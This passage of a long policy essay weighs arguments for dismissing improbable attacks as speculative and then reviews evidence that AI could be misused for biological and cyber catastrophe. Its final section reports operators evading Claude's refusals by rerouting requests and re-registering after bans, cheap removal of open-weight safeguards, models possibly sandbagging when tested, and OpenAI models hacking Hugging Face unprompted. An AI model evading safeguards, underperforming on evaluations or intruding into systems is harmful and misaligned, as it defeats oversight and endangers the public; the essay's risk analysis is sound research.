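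The agency also argued that moving fuel would not make a plant's neighbours much safer. Its safety goals limit each neighbour's risk of dying, and that risk was already far below the limit because people would leave before receiving a large dose. The argument is correct about the risk of dying, but it gives little weight to the main harm from a fire, which is that millions of people might be unable to return home. The NRC's test for dirty-bomb materials has the same weakness.

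### When almost any rule passes

As the loss in the formula grows, the break-even frequency falls in proportion. For the earlier rule, which costs $100 million a year and removes half the risk, the results are:

| Loss from one attack | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 50 years |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 5,000 years |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 500,000 years |

People can argue sensibly about whether an attack is likely once in 50 years, but nobody has evidence that would distinguish one attack in 5,000 years from one in 500,000. A rule against a large enough catastrophe therefore passes a cost-benefit test unless someone can show that the attack is practically impossible. Even a rule that does very little can pass. If this rule removed only 1% of the risk, it would still break even with a $100 trillion attack expected once in 10,000 years.

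The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, objects that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite". A nuclear plant might melt down, but a country that refuses to build one might run out of power and collapse. An analyst who includes an extreme loss from doing nothing should, to be fair, also look for extreme losses from acting.

LaTourrette and Willis argue that expected losses can mislead when the harm is irreversible, and that limiting the worst outcome may be justified even if doing so costs slightly more than the estimated benefits. How much a society should pay to avoid ruin is a matter of judgement that a break-even frequency can't settle. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) notes that the President and the officials he appoints make the final decision on how to combine what analysts can quantify with what they can't.

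Evidence about the chance of attack is also scarce. Mueller and Stewart suggested estimating it from insurance prices. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541, which implies a yearly chance of attack below 1 in 30,000. But the federal government had promised to pay much of the cost of a very large attack, so insurers could charge less than the full risk would require. The premium is also for an ordinary commercial building, so a regulator can learn little from it about the risk to a reactor or a virus laboratory.

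Analysts can make the test more demanding by comparing rules with each other. Suppose a cheaper rule costs $20 million a year and removes 40% of the risk of the $10 billion attack. It breaks even at one attack in 200 years. The original rule costs $80 million a year more and removes only another 10% of the risk, so the extra spending breaks even at $80 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.1) = 0.08 attacks a year, or one every 12.5 years. An official who expects such an attack about once in 50 years should choose the cheaper rule, even though the more expensive one also breaks even. If the two rules removed equal shares of the risk, the official could choose the cheaper one without estimating how often attacks happen.

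## Should an attack judged improbable be set aside as speculative?

Officials can use break-even analysis to calculate how often an attack would have to succeed for a rule to be worth its cost, but they still have to decide whether attacks that frequent are believable. An official who finds them unbelievable may call the attack speculative and leave it out of the rule. The arguments for leaving it out support sensible limits on what a rule covers and costs, but a low judged probability isn't enough reason by itself to exclude an attack. Officials have made serious mistakes both by dismissing improbable attacks and by treating them as certain.

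### Fear and probability

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* that people who feel strong emotion think about how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is, which he calls probability neglect. This helps terrorists, who can cause far more fear than the risk justifies, and it can push governments into unjustified or counterproductive rules.

*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes two experiments in which people's answers changed little or not at all with the probability of harm. In one, people read a vivid description of cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water and said how much they would pay to remove the risk. They offered about the same amount when the risk was ten times as large. In the other, people said how much payment they would want for facing a painful but harmless electric shock, and the amount was the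 same whether the chance of a shock was 1% or 100%.

These were quick personal reactions, whereas a regulator has months and a staff of analysts. But Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that public pressure leads governments into the same neglect. People also make the opposite mistake. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, argued in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) that people struggle to take a disaster seriously when it has no historical record, according to *Thinking about the indeterminate* in Issues in Science and Technology. People may therefore pay too much attention to an attack that was on television last week and too little to one that nobody has ever seen.

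Probability neglect is a good reason to distrust a rule written in the weeks after an attack, and to ask how frequent attacks would have to be to justify it, but it isn't evidence that the attack is unlikely. Regulators also can't correct for it by looking at the probability when nobody can estimate that probability. Sunstein accepts that fear is itself a harm, so a government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits of doing so outweigh the costs.

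### Where a rule should stop

People can always imagine another attack, so every rule needs a cut-off. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, made this point to the 9/11 Commission. According to *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the commission's 2004 report, he thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of threat reports.

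But regulators can base the cut-off on something other than probability. The design basis threat stops at a certain strength of attacker, and the FDA's ratings depend on how easy an attack would be. Different plots also share steps, so a regulator needs to study only enough scenarios to find those steps. For example, a strong, locked cockpit door obstructs a hijacker who wants hostages as well as one who wants to crash the aircraft. The commission listed stronger doors among the changes that a serious study of suicide hijacking could have suggested.

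Regulators still need some limit on which attacks they consider. But judged likelihood is a poor basis for that limit, because it is usually the least reliable thing a regulator knows about an attack.

### What else the money could do

Spending to guard against an improbable attack can take money from reducing dangers that kill people every year. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, uses tsunamis to show how to compare the two. If one tsunami a century kills 250,000 people, the average is 2,500 deaths a year. Sirens and public education would probably cost less than the average yearly loss and so be worth funding. Moving everybody away from the coast would cost more than it saved, except in the most exposed places. It would be a mistake to compare the annual cost of a precaution with the whole loss from a disaster that comes once a century.

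Protection can also cause harm. In his book *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein calls the dangers that regulation creates or increases "substitute risks". Cockpit doors designed to keep hijackers out created one. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. A fair assessment of the doors has to include those deaths as well as the hijackings the doors may have prevented.

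But regulators rarely divide a single budget. If a nuclear operator hires fewer guards, its owners and customers keep the savings, and none of the money goes to hospitals. The argument applies more directly to public budgets and to an agency's own staff, who can't study everything. It justifies a limit on what a rule may cost, and cheap measures will often fall under that limit. Setting the limit requires at least a rough estimate of the attack's likelihood, so the argument is weakest for attacks whose probability nobody can estimate.

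### Leaving attackers to the state, and keeping plans secret

Companies often argue that stopping attackers is the government's job, and American nuclear rules do leave defense against foreign armies to the government. This argument doesn't depend on how likely an attack is.

The weakness of leaving attacks to the state is that the state may not be preparing for them. Before September 11, the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) prepared for hijacked aircraft arriving from overseas, and the FAA reacted to specific, credible threats. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody was analysing weaknesses inside the country more broadly. It wrote that agencies sometimes match their abilities to their mission "by defining away the hardest part of their job". A regulator can reasonably leave an attack to the state if a particular agency has accepted the task and could act in time to prevent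 the damage.

Another argument for leaving attacks out of public rules is that describing them may help attackers. Publishing details such as the weak points of a particular building is dangerous, but a regulator can keep those details secret and still require the protection, as the NRC does with the size of the attacking force. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that an attack is speculative. A description can help an attacker only if the attack could work, so an agency that refuses to publish a scenario because it would help terrorists has partly conceded that the scenario is feasible. The NRC used both arguments in 2002, when it refused to study an attack on the proposed fuel store in Utah.

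### When neglect makes an attack more likely

The arguments for requiring protection start from the fact that attackers can choose how to attack. An adaptive adversary looks for whatever the defender has ignored, so an attack can become more likely because defenders judged it improbable and left it unguarded. The 9/11 Commission noted that al-Qaeda adapted when some of its operatives failed to get into the United States. The Commission doubted that a watchlist alone would have prevented the attacks, even if the list had caught two of the hijackers who did get in.

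Yet most undefended places are never attacked, because there are far more of them than there are attackers. A country has thousands of shopping centres. Guarding one would mostly send an attacker to another, and leaving it unguarded hardly raises the danger there. Leaving a target unguarded matters much more if attackers especially want that kind of target and can see that it is unprotected.

Reactors and laboratories that hold dangerous viruses are the clearest cases, since an attacker could do as much harm at few other targets. Even if guards at a reactor only divert the attacker to a shopping centre, the country is better off, because the attack will probably do less damage there. For such targets, a low estimate of the chance of attack made while the guards are in place can't justify removing them, because the guards may be the reason an attack is improbable.

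### A small chance of enormous harm

An attack can be improbable and still account for most of the expected loss, if the harm is large enough. Posner's *Catastrophe* applies this reasoning to bioterrorism, asteroids, climate change and accidents in particle accelerators. He turned break-even analysis round to ask what probability a government's current spending implies:

implied yearly probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the event happens.

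Parson (2007) goes through the figures in *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book. Posner's worst-case biological attack would kill 100 million Americans. At $7 million a life, the loss is $700 trillion, which he raised to $1,000 trillion to cover other harm. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year to prevent such attacks, which implies an annual probability of $2 billion ÷ $1,000 trillion, or two in a million. Posner believed the true probability was much higher and concluded that the country should do more.

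Parson agreed with that conclusion but not with the method, which compares total spending with total loss and leaves out how much the spending reduces the risk. The right amount to spend is nothing if no available measure would make a catastrophe less likely, however large the loss, and it may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove the danger. The method also doesn't help in choosing what to do about bioterrorism, where the main options are police powers and restrictions on research. Parson thought that weighing those against civil liberties would require an assessment that was secret and trusted, and saw no obvious way to get one.

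The result also depends on a guessed probability. Parson put the chance of a catastrophic biological attack at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 a year. Posner's loss figure then gives an expected loss of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year. The upper figure is most of what the American economy produced in a year at the time, and anyone who accepts it should support almost any measure that works. The case for such measures is a hundred times weaker at the lower figure.

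Parson points out that moderate disasters may contribute more to the expected loss than the worst ones, because they are so much more common. For example, on Clauset and Woodard's curve for terrorist attacks, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare, so attacks that kill 1,000 to 10,000 people would cause only about 40% (10/25) as many deaths in the long run as attacks that kill 100 to 1,000.

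A regulator who argues that the extreme case matters most needs a reason to think that the harm could grow faster than the probability shrinks. This is plausible for a contagious disease because, unlike the damage from a truck bomb, it keeps spreading after the attacker has finished. Irreversible harm also calls for extra caution, since nobody can correct the mistake later. Low probability is a weak reason to do nothing about such attacks, though a regulator still has to show that the proposed rule would help.

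### The one percent doctrine

Worst-case reasoning goes wrong when it ignores probability altogether. In November 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Osama bin Laden had met a former senior official of Pakistan's nuclear programme. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney said that if there was even a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were "a certainty". Suskind named his 2006 book, *The One Percent Doctrine*, after this rule.

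The doctrine is partly sensible, because a 1% chance of a nuclear attack is large and worth urgent investigation. Its mistake is to treat that chance as a certainty. The average nuclear explosion in the insurers' model used for the passport study caused a loss of $42 billion. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $420 million, but an official who treats the attack as certain could justify spending 100 times as much.

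The doctrine is also impossible to follow consistently because, as Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes, nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening. The Bush administration did not act on every such threat. The magazine argues that in practice the doctrine gave officials an excuse to ignore analysis they didn't want.

The doctrine also ignores the harm the response might do. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, reviewed Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the *London Review of Books* and used the invasion of Iraq as his main example. The United States acted partly on the chance that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction and might give them to terrorists. He had none, and the war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. Iraq is an imperfect test of the doctrine, because many people who feared the weapons thought they were far more than 1%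 likely to exist. But a response that could itself be a catastrophe needs justification even when the threat is 20% or 30% likely.

A regulator who leaves an improbable attack out of a calculation treats its probability as zero. This is the same kind of mistake Cheney made when he treated a small probability as a certainty.

### Pascal's mugging

A philosophical puzzle shows that even careful multiplication can go wrong when the stakes have no upper limit. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines an unarmed mugger who asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises a magical reward in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra days of happy life for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is

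10^18 × 10^−16 = 100 days,

so Pascal, who always maximises expected value, hands over his wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had named the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He pointed out that a person can name a bigger number far more easily than a listener can justify a correspondingly smaller probability. He thought it absurd to pay the mugger but admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

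Someone who wants a safety rule could use the same trick, raising the imagined death toll until the rule passes. This is a good objection to some arguments, but people use it too widely. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that some people apply the term to any argument with high stakes, though it properly requires a tiny probability as well. Parson's lowest guess for a catastrophic biological attack, 1 in 10,000 a year, is a trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger, which is far too high for the objection to apply.

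A good way to tell a reasonable precaution against an improbable attack from a Pascal's mugging is to ask whether evidence could change the conclusion. If engineers showed that an attack was physically impossible, an honest supporter of the rule would drop it, whereas the mugger would just promise more. Asking whether the scenario is realistic is less reliable, because *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* constructs a mugging without magic, from plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it. It also matters whether the precaution clearly lowers the risk. A lock on a virus laboratory makes theft harder, with little chance of making it easier, but Pascal cannot tell whether paying the mugger or refusing would bring the bigger reward.

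A regulator can ask for some evidence that an attack could work before weighing how many people it might kill. This excludes invented catastrophes without requiring anyone to show that an attack is likely.

### What a lack of precedent shows

Officials often treat an attack as remote because nobody has carried one out. Suppose nobody has attacked a certain kind of plant in 50 years. If the chance of an attack were 6% a year, the probability of such a record would be only about 5% (0.94^50), but if the chance were 1% a year, it would be about 60% (0.99^50). The record is therefore good evidence against a yearly chance as high as 6%, but it barely helps to distinguish 1% from 0.01%. Even this assumes that the chance stayed the same throughout, which is wrong if attackers have acquired new aims or tools.

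Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, had both. It set up a weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed what it believed was botulinum toxin near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. The product was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 it released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died but no people were hurt, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Its chemical attacks were deadlier. In 1994 it killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto with the nerve agent sarin, and on 20 March 1995 it released sarin on the Tokyo underground. *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016) reports that 13 people eventually died from the Tokyo attack and more than 5,500 were injured.

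Both sides can cite the history of Aum Shinrikyo. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that because a group with money, dedicated staff and strong motives had still failed to make a biological weapon that could kill on a large scale, making one must be much harder than many people claimed. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary who led a later study of the sect, concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). But Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, found that repeated failure did not discourage the sect. An official who dismissed the sect in early 1994 because its weapons had never worked would have been proved wrong within months.

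Rosenau's article came out in the summer of 2001, shortly before the anthrax letters. The letters killed five people, not large numbers, and if the FBI identified the right man, the sender was an expert who already worked with anthrax, not an outsider who had to learn. They therefore don't refute Rosenau, but they show that whether an attack is "too difficult for terrorists" depends on particular people's skills and access, which vary and can change.

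According to Bleek, the letters and Aum's programme are the only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. Two cases are too few to estimate a frequency, but they show that such an attack is possible, that killing large numbers with one is hard, and that a skilled insider can get further than a rich sect. A regulator could reasonably conclude that laboratory staff need more attention than strangers do, without estimating how often either will attack.

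### Hindsight and false alarms

September 11 is the usual example of a dismissed attack that happened, but anyone who uses it has to allow for hindsight. Once people know what happened, the clues that pointed to it stand out from all the others. The 9/11 Commission opened a chapter of its report with this warning, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on Pearl Harbor. People also misremember what they used to believe. *Recollection Bias and the Combat of Terrorism* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2005) reports a survey of Americans after the attacks in which more than half said their estimate of the terrorist threat was no higher than before September 11. Nobody had recorded their earlier estimates, so some may have remembered correctly, but the paper cites insurance markets and government spending as evidence that most did not.

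A fair judgement considers what officials knew at the time and what looking further would have required. In August 1999, FAA intelligence analysts listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the ways bin Laden's followers might seize an aircraft. They judged it unlikely because a dead hijacker couldn't bargain for the release of prisoners. That inference was reasonable for the hijackers of the 1970s and 1980s, but evidence the government already had made it doubtful by 1999. A national intelligence estimate had warned in 1995 that the men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 had wanted to kill many people, not to achieve a traditional political goal. In 1994, Algerian hijackers had probably intended to blow up an airliner over Paris.

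NORAD planners also considered an exercise scenario in which a hijacked airliner would fly in from overseas and crash into the Pentagon. They dropped it as too unrealistic and as a distraction from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

Assigning a few analysts to look further would have cost little, and officials had a poor excuse for not doing it. The commission argued that analysts who put themselves in the terrorists' place would soon have seen that such a plot needed a suicidal person who could fly a large jet. They could then have asked other agencies to report suspicious flight students. In the summer of 2001 the FBI had two such cases, one in Arizona and one in Minnesota, but nobody connected them with a possible attack. This argument also benefits from hindsight, since the commission already knew which clue mattered. Officials had a good excuse for not taking expensive measures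 such as buying more interceptors. The commission accepted that reorganising the country's air defences against a threat that had never materialised would have been "a tough sell".

The record also includes feared attacks that never came. In 2003 American authorities suspected al-Qaeda of hiding messages about its targets in digital images. They repeatedly sent soldiers to Grand Central Station in New York and raised the national threat level, but the messages did not exist, as Waldron recounts. According to The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind's book also describes nationwide alerts about shopping malls, banks and supermarkets that were based on what a mentally disturbed prisoner said under torture.

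Precautions may have deterred an attack that never came, but that explanation doesn't work when the intelligence was worthless. These false alarms came from acting on unchecked reports. Requiring standing protection, such as a stronger cockpit door, is different because its value doesn't depend on any single report being true.

### Building protection in early

Waiting for better evidence can be expensive if protection is hard to add later. Suppose a thicker wall adds $10 million to the cost of a new plant, but strengthening the finished building would cost $60 million. Ignoring interest and any attack in the meantime, building the wall now is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it later is above 10/60, or one in six.

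The chance that somebody will eventually require the wall can be much higher than the chance of an attack on this plant. Regulators often tighten the rules for a whole industry after an attack somewhere else, as the NRC did after the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. An owner who thinks an attack on the plant is very unlikely may still save money by preparing for a stricter rule.

Waiting has advantages too, since a designer who acts early may protect against the wrong attack. Some protection is also easy to add later. American airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors to their existing fleets within about a year and a half of September 11. Medtronic, by contrast, had to recall insulin pumps because it couldn't fix them with an update. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for things that are hard to change once built, such as walls, the distance between backup systems,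 and devices that can't accept updates.

### How the arguments depend on the meaning of "speculative"

Calling an attack "speculative" can mean that it is thought improbable, that it is impossible to quantify, or that it has never been shown to be feasible. Most of these arguments against setting an attack aside as speculative apply to only one or two of those meanings.

| Argument | How it depends on the meaning |
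|---|---|
| Fear makes people ignore probability | Useful if the attack is thought improbable, but not if nobody can estimate the probability |
| A rule needs a cut-off | Applies to all three, but the cut-off need not be a probability |
| The money would do more good elsewhere | Needs at least a rough probability |
| Stopping attackers is the state's job | Applies whatever the probability |
| Publishing scenarios helps attackers | Assumes that the attack is feasible |
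| Neglect attracts attackers | Answers "thought improbable" |
| A small chance of enormous harm can dominate | Answers "thought improbable", but needs some evidence that the attack is feasible |
| Lack of precedent is weak evidence | Answers "never shown to be feasible", and "thought improbable" if the estimate rests on past attacks |
| Adding protection later costs more | Applies to all three, most strongly if proof would come only with an attack |

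An agency that calls an attack speculative should therefore say which meaning it intends and why. The FAA's analysts did so in 1999, when they wrote that a suicide hijacking was unlikely because it left no room for bargaining. A colleague could have checked that reason against the 1995 estimate and found it weak. NORAD's planners called their scenario "too unrealistic", which could have meant that terrorists wouldn't want to carry it out or that they couldn't, so a colleague wouldn't have known which claim to check.

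## How strong is the evidence that AI could be misused for catastrophe?

Officials who call catastrophic misuse of AI speculative should say whether they mean it is improbable, impossible to quantify or never shown to be feasible. The answer differs between cyber and biological attacks. AI models have broken into a real company's systems, and criminals and governments already use them in cyberattacks. For biological weapons, the evidence consists mainly of tests, forecasts and a few ambiguous cases, and the largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025.

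### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm. Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what attackers could do without it. A chatbot might greatly improve a student's laboratory skills, but it adds no risk of an attack if the student would never commit one.

Measuring how much AI would help an attacker requires a comparison with people who don't have it. A 2023 study without such a comparison concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, even to people with little training. RAND then ran an exercise with 45 participants, comparing groups that had only the internet with groups that also had a chatbot. The attack plans of the groups with chatbots did not score significantly higher, according to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review that found the same result in every study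 up to then that had an internet-only group. These studies mostly tested planning and finding information, though, and a good plan doesn't show that its writer could carry it out.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn skills needed to make a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They worked without a teacher for up to 156 hours over eight weeks. A randomly chosen group of 77 had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had only the internet.

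Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. AI looked more useful on other measures. In the AI group, 69% learned to keep human cells alive, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

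The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but weak evidence that they had no effect. When planning it, the researchers assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some of an attacker's hardest problems, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants attempt the tasks separately.

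A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes some of the novices' failures to using the wrong materials or method. Many readers had instead concluded that novices failed because a chatbot can't teach hands-on skill. The paper re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a choice of materials that a computer could make. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 of them had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, not 21%.

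The models had often given wrong advice, and the 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Failures caused by wrong advice are more worrying than failures caused by a lack of manual skill, because developers correct wrong advice as they improve their models. But the 41% may be too high for everyone else, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

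The newest model in the trial, Claude Opus 4.1, became available four days before it ended. Anthropic has since released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 5, as well as Claude Fable 5. It is hard to run trials at this pace. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. No laboratory trial of that size appears to have tested the 2026 models yet.

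### Written tests and developers' own trials

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people without biology training attempted eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, so the finding that AI improved accuracy is more reliable than the exact figure.

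The best-known test of expert knowledge is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, designed it to cover practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Experts average about 22%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 30%. The table below, which draws on *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), gives later scores. Its last column gives findings from the developers' own studies. For the first two models, it shows how much AI raised people's scores for written laboratory protocols.

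| Model | Released | VCT score | Developer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | About 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 38% | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 52% | "Modest" uplift |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Not reported | No plan both greatly improved and likely to succeed |

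Opus 4.5 came very close to a doubling, which Anthropic had chosen as its warning level. But the samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences between the Claude models may be due to chance. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Outsiders can't repeat these trials. Each developer also has a commercial interest in the result, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as dangerous without conclusive evidence.

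Models now answer nearly every question correctly on some older tests, so those tests are no longer useful. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent improvement is concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real risks. Newer models still fail many of these tasks. On a 2026 set of 111 biosecurity problems from the software company LatchBio, success rates ranged from 25% to 50%, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest.

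A developer's safeguards protect only the models it controls, and anyone can download an open-weight model and change it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says her team found that several open-weight models had abilities comparable to those of the leading models, and safeguards that were cheap and easy to remove.

### Skill, materials and motive

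Sceptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to a biological attack. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the barrier for an untrained person is often skill. Active Site's trial supports the sceptics, since more than nine in ten people in each group failed to complete the core tasks.

Scientists at SecureBio reply that "skill" includes both basic techniques, which a beginner can learn within weeks, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic techniques. The trial supports part of this, because more than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow human cells. But most of them could not do the rest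 in 156 hours. An attacker might keep trying for a year, and no trial has measured how much the extra time would help.

Guerra calls getting information from a model one small step, after which an attacker must still obtain materials, make and test the agent, and release it. This is a strong point about chatbots, but how hard it is to obtain materials depends on how well they are controlled, and American law still doesn't require companies to screen DNA orders.

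The argument that people with the skill to carry out a biological attack almost never want to has the most historical support. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history.

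The rarity of people willing to carry out such an attack is reassuring only while few people have the skill. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten million would attack if able to. Among a million capable people, the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI made 100 million people capable, it would be ten. The trial with novices suggests that the models of mid-2025 were nowhere near giving that many people the skill. But most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about AI helping a disgruntled virologist than a complete beginner, and trials with novices can't measure that danger.

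Chatbots may also be less of a concern than specialised biology models. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks chatbots have a fairly limited effect on today's risk but that this could change as specialised biology models improve, according to enikos.gr's Greek summary of a *New York Times* analysis.

### Suspicious biological research

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. In one, its filters blocked a request to help write a grant application for research on making a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. The request came through another company's platform. When Claude refused a request, the platform sent it to less restrictive models.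 After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator returned under new identities (Singh 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*).

Anthropic also found about 35 research projects of possible concern in 30 days, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. But the company said it could not "assert that they intended harm", as CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine, so the cases don't show that anyone was making a weapon. They do show that skilled people want AI's help with dangerous biology and will evade restrictions to get it, which is relevant to the worry about experts.

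Terrorists have used AI for other weapons. The Nigerian militant group Boko Haram used ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots for combat operations and to design explosive devices, according to University of Cambridge research published in July 2026 and reported in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This shows that violent groups are willing to use AI, but how much it helped Boko Haram is harder to know because the group was making bombs long before chatbots existed.

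### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is much stronger, partly because researchers can safely let a model attempt a whole attack. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The restriction could have been partly for publicity, but the UK government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, using a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over.

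According to Anterola and colleagues, no model from before 2026 had completed all 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten, and OpenAI reported two successes in ten for GPT-5.5. With only ten attempts, six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, but even one success shows that a model can do it. Models also did better when testers gave them more computing power, with no sign of levelling off, so a failure may only mean the tester stopped too soon.

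Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in June. It found the model about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but not clearly better at finding them for a given budget. If the trend continued, other models would match it at exploiting flaws by about November 2026, so restricting one model gave defenders only months to prepare. Other AI systems were already finding flaws in large numbers, and one had found 203 previously unknown weaknesses in open-source software.

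Trials on a test network don't measure how often models would succeed against real companies, whose staff can notice an intruder and respond. But in July 2026 OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a person directing them. The incident is evidence that models can break into a real company, but it isn't evidence of how criminals use them, because no human attacker was misusing them.

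Anthropic's September report on deliberate misuse describes spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups using Claude, and says that lone individuals can now create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). The cases include state-sponsored groups generating malware (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. They also don't show how much Claude added to the attackers' abilities, because a state's hackers could have written malware without it. The claim about lone individuals matters more for marginal risk, since it concerns people who previously couldn't attack at all.

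### What forecasters expect

Researchers cannot carry out a complete biological attack as a test, so they have asked experts to estimate probabilities. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in general forecasting. Participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under various conditions.

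| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and DNA orders | 0.4% |

If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, raising its annual probability from 0.3% to 1.5% adds 1,200 expected deaths a year. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that o3 had matched them by April 2025.

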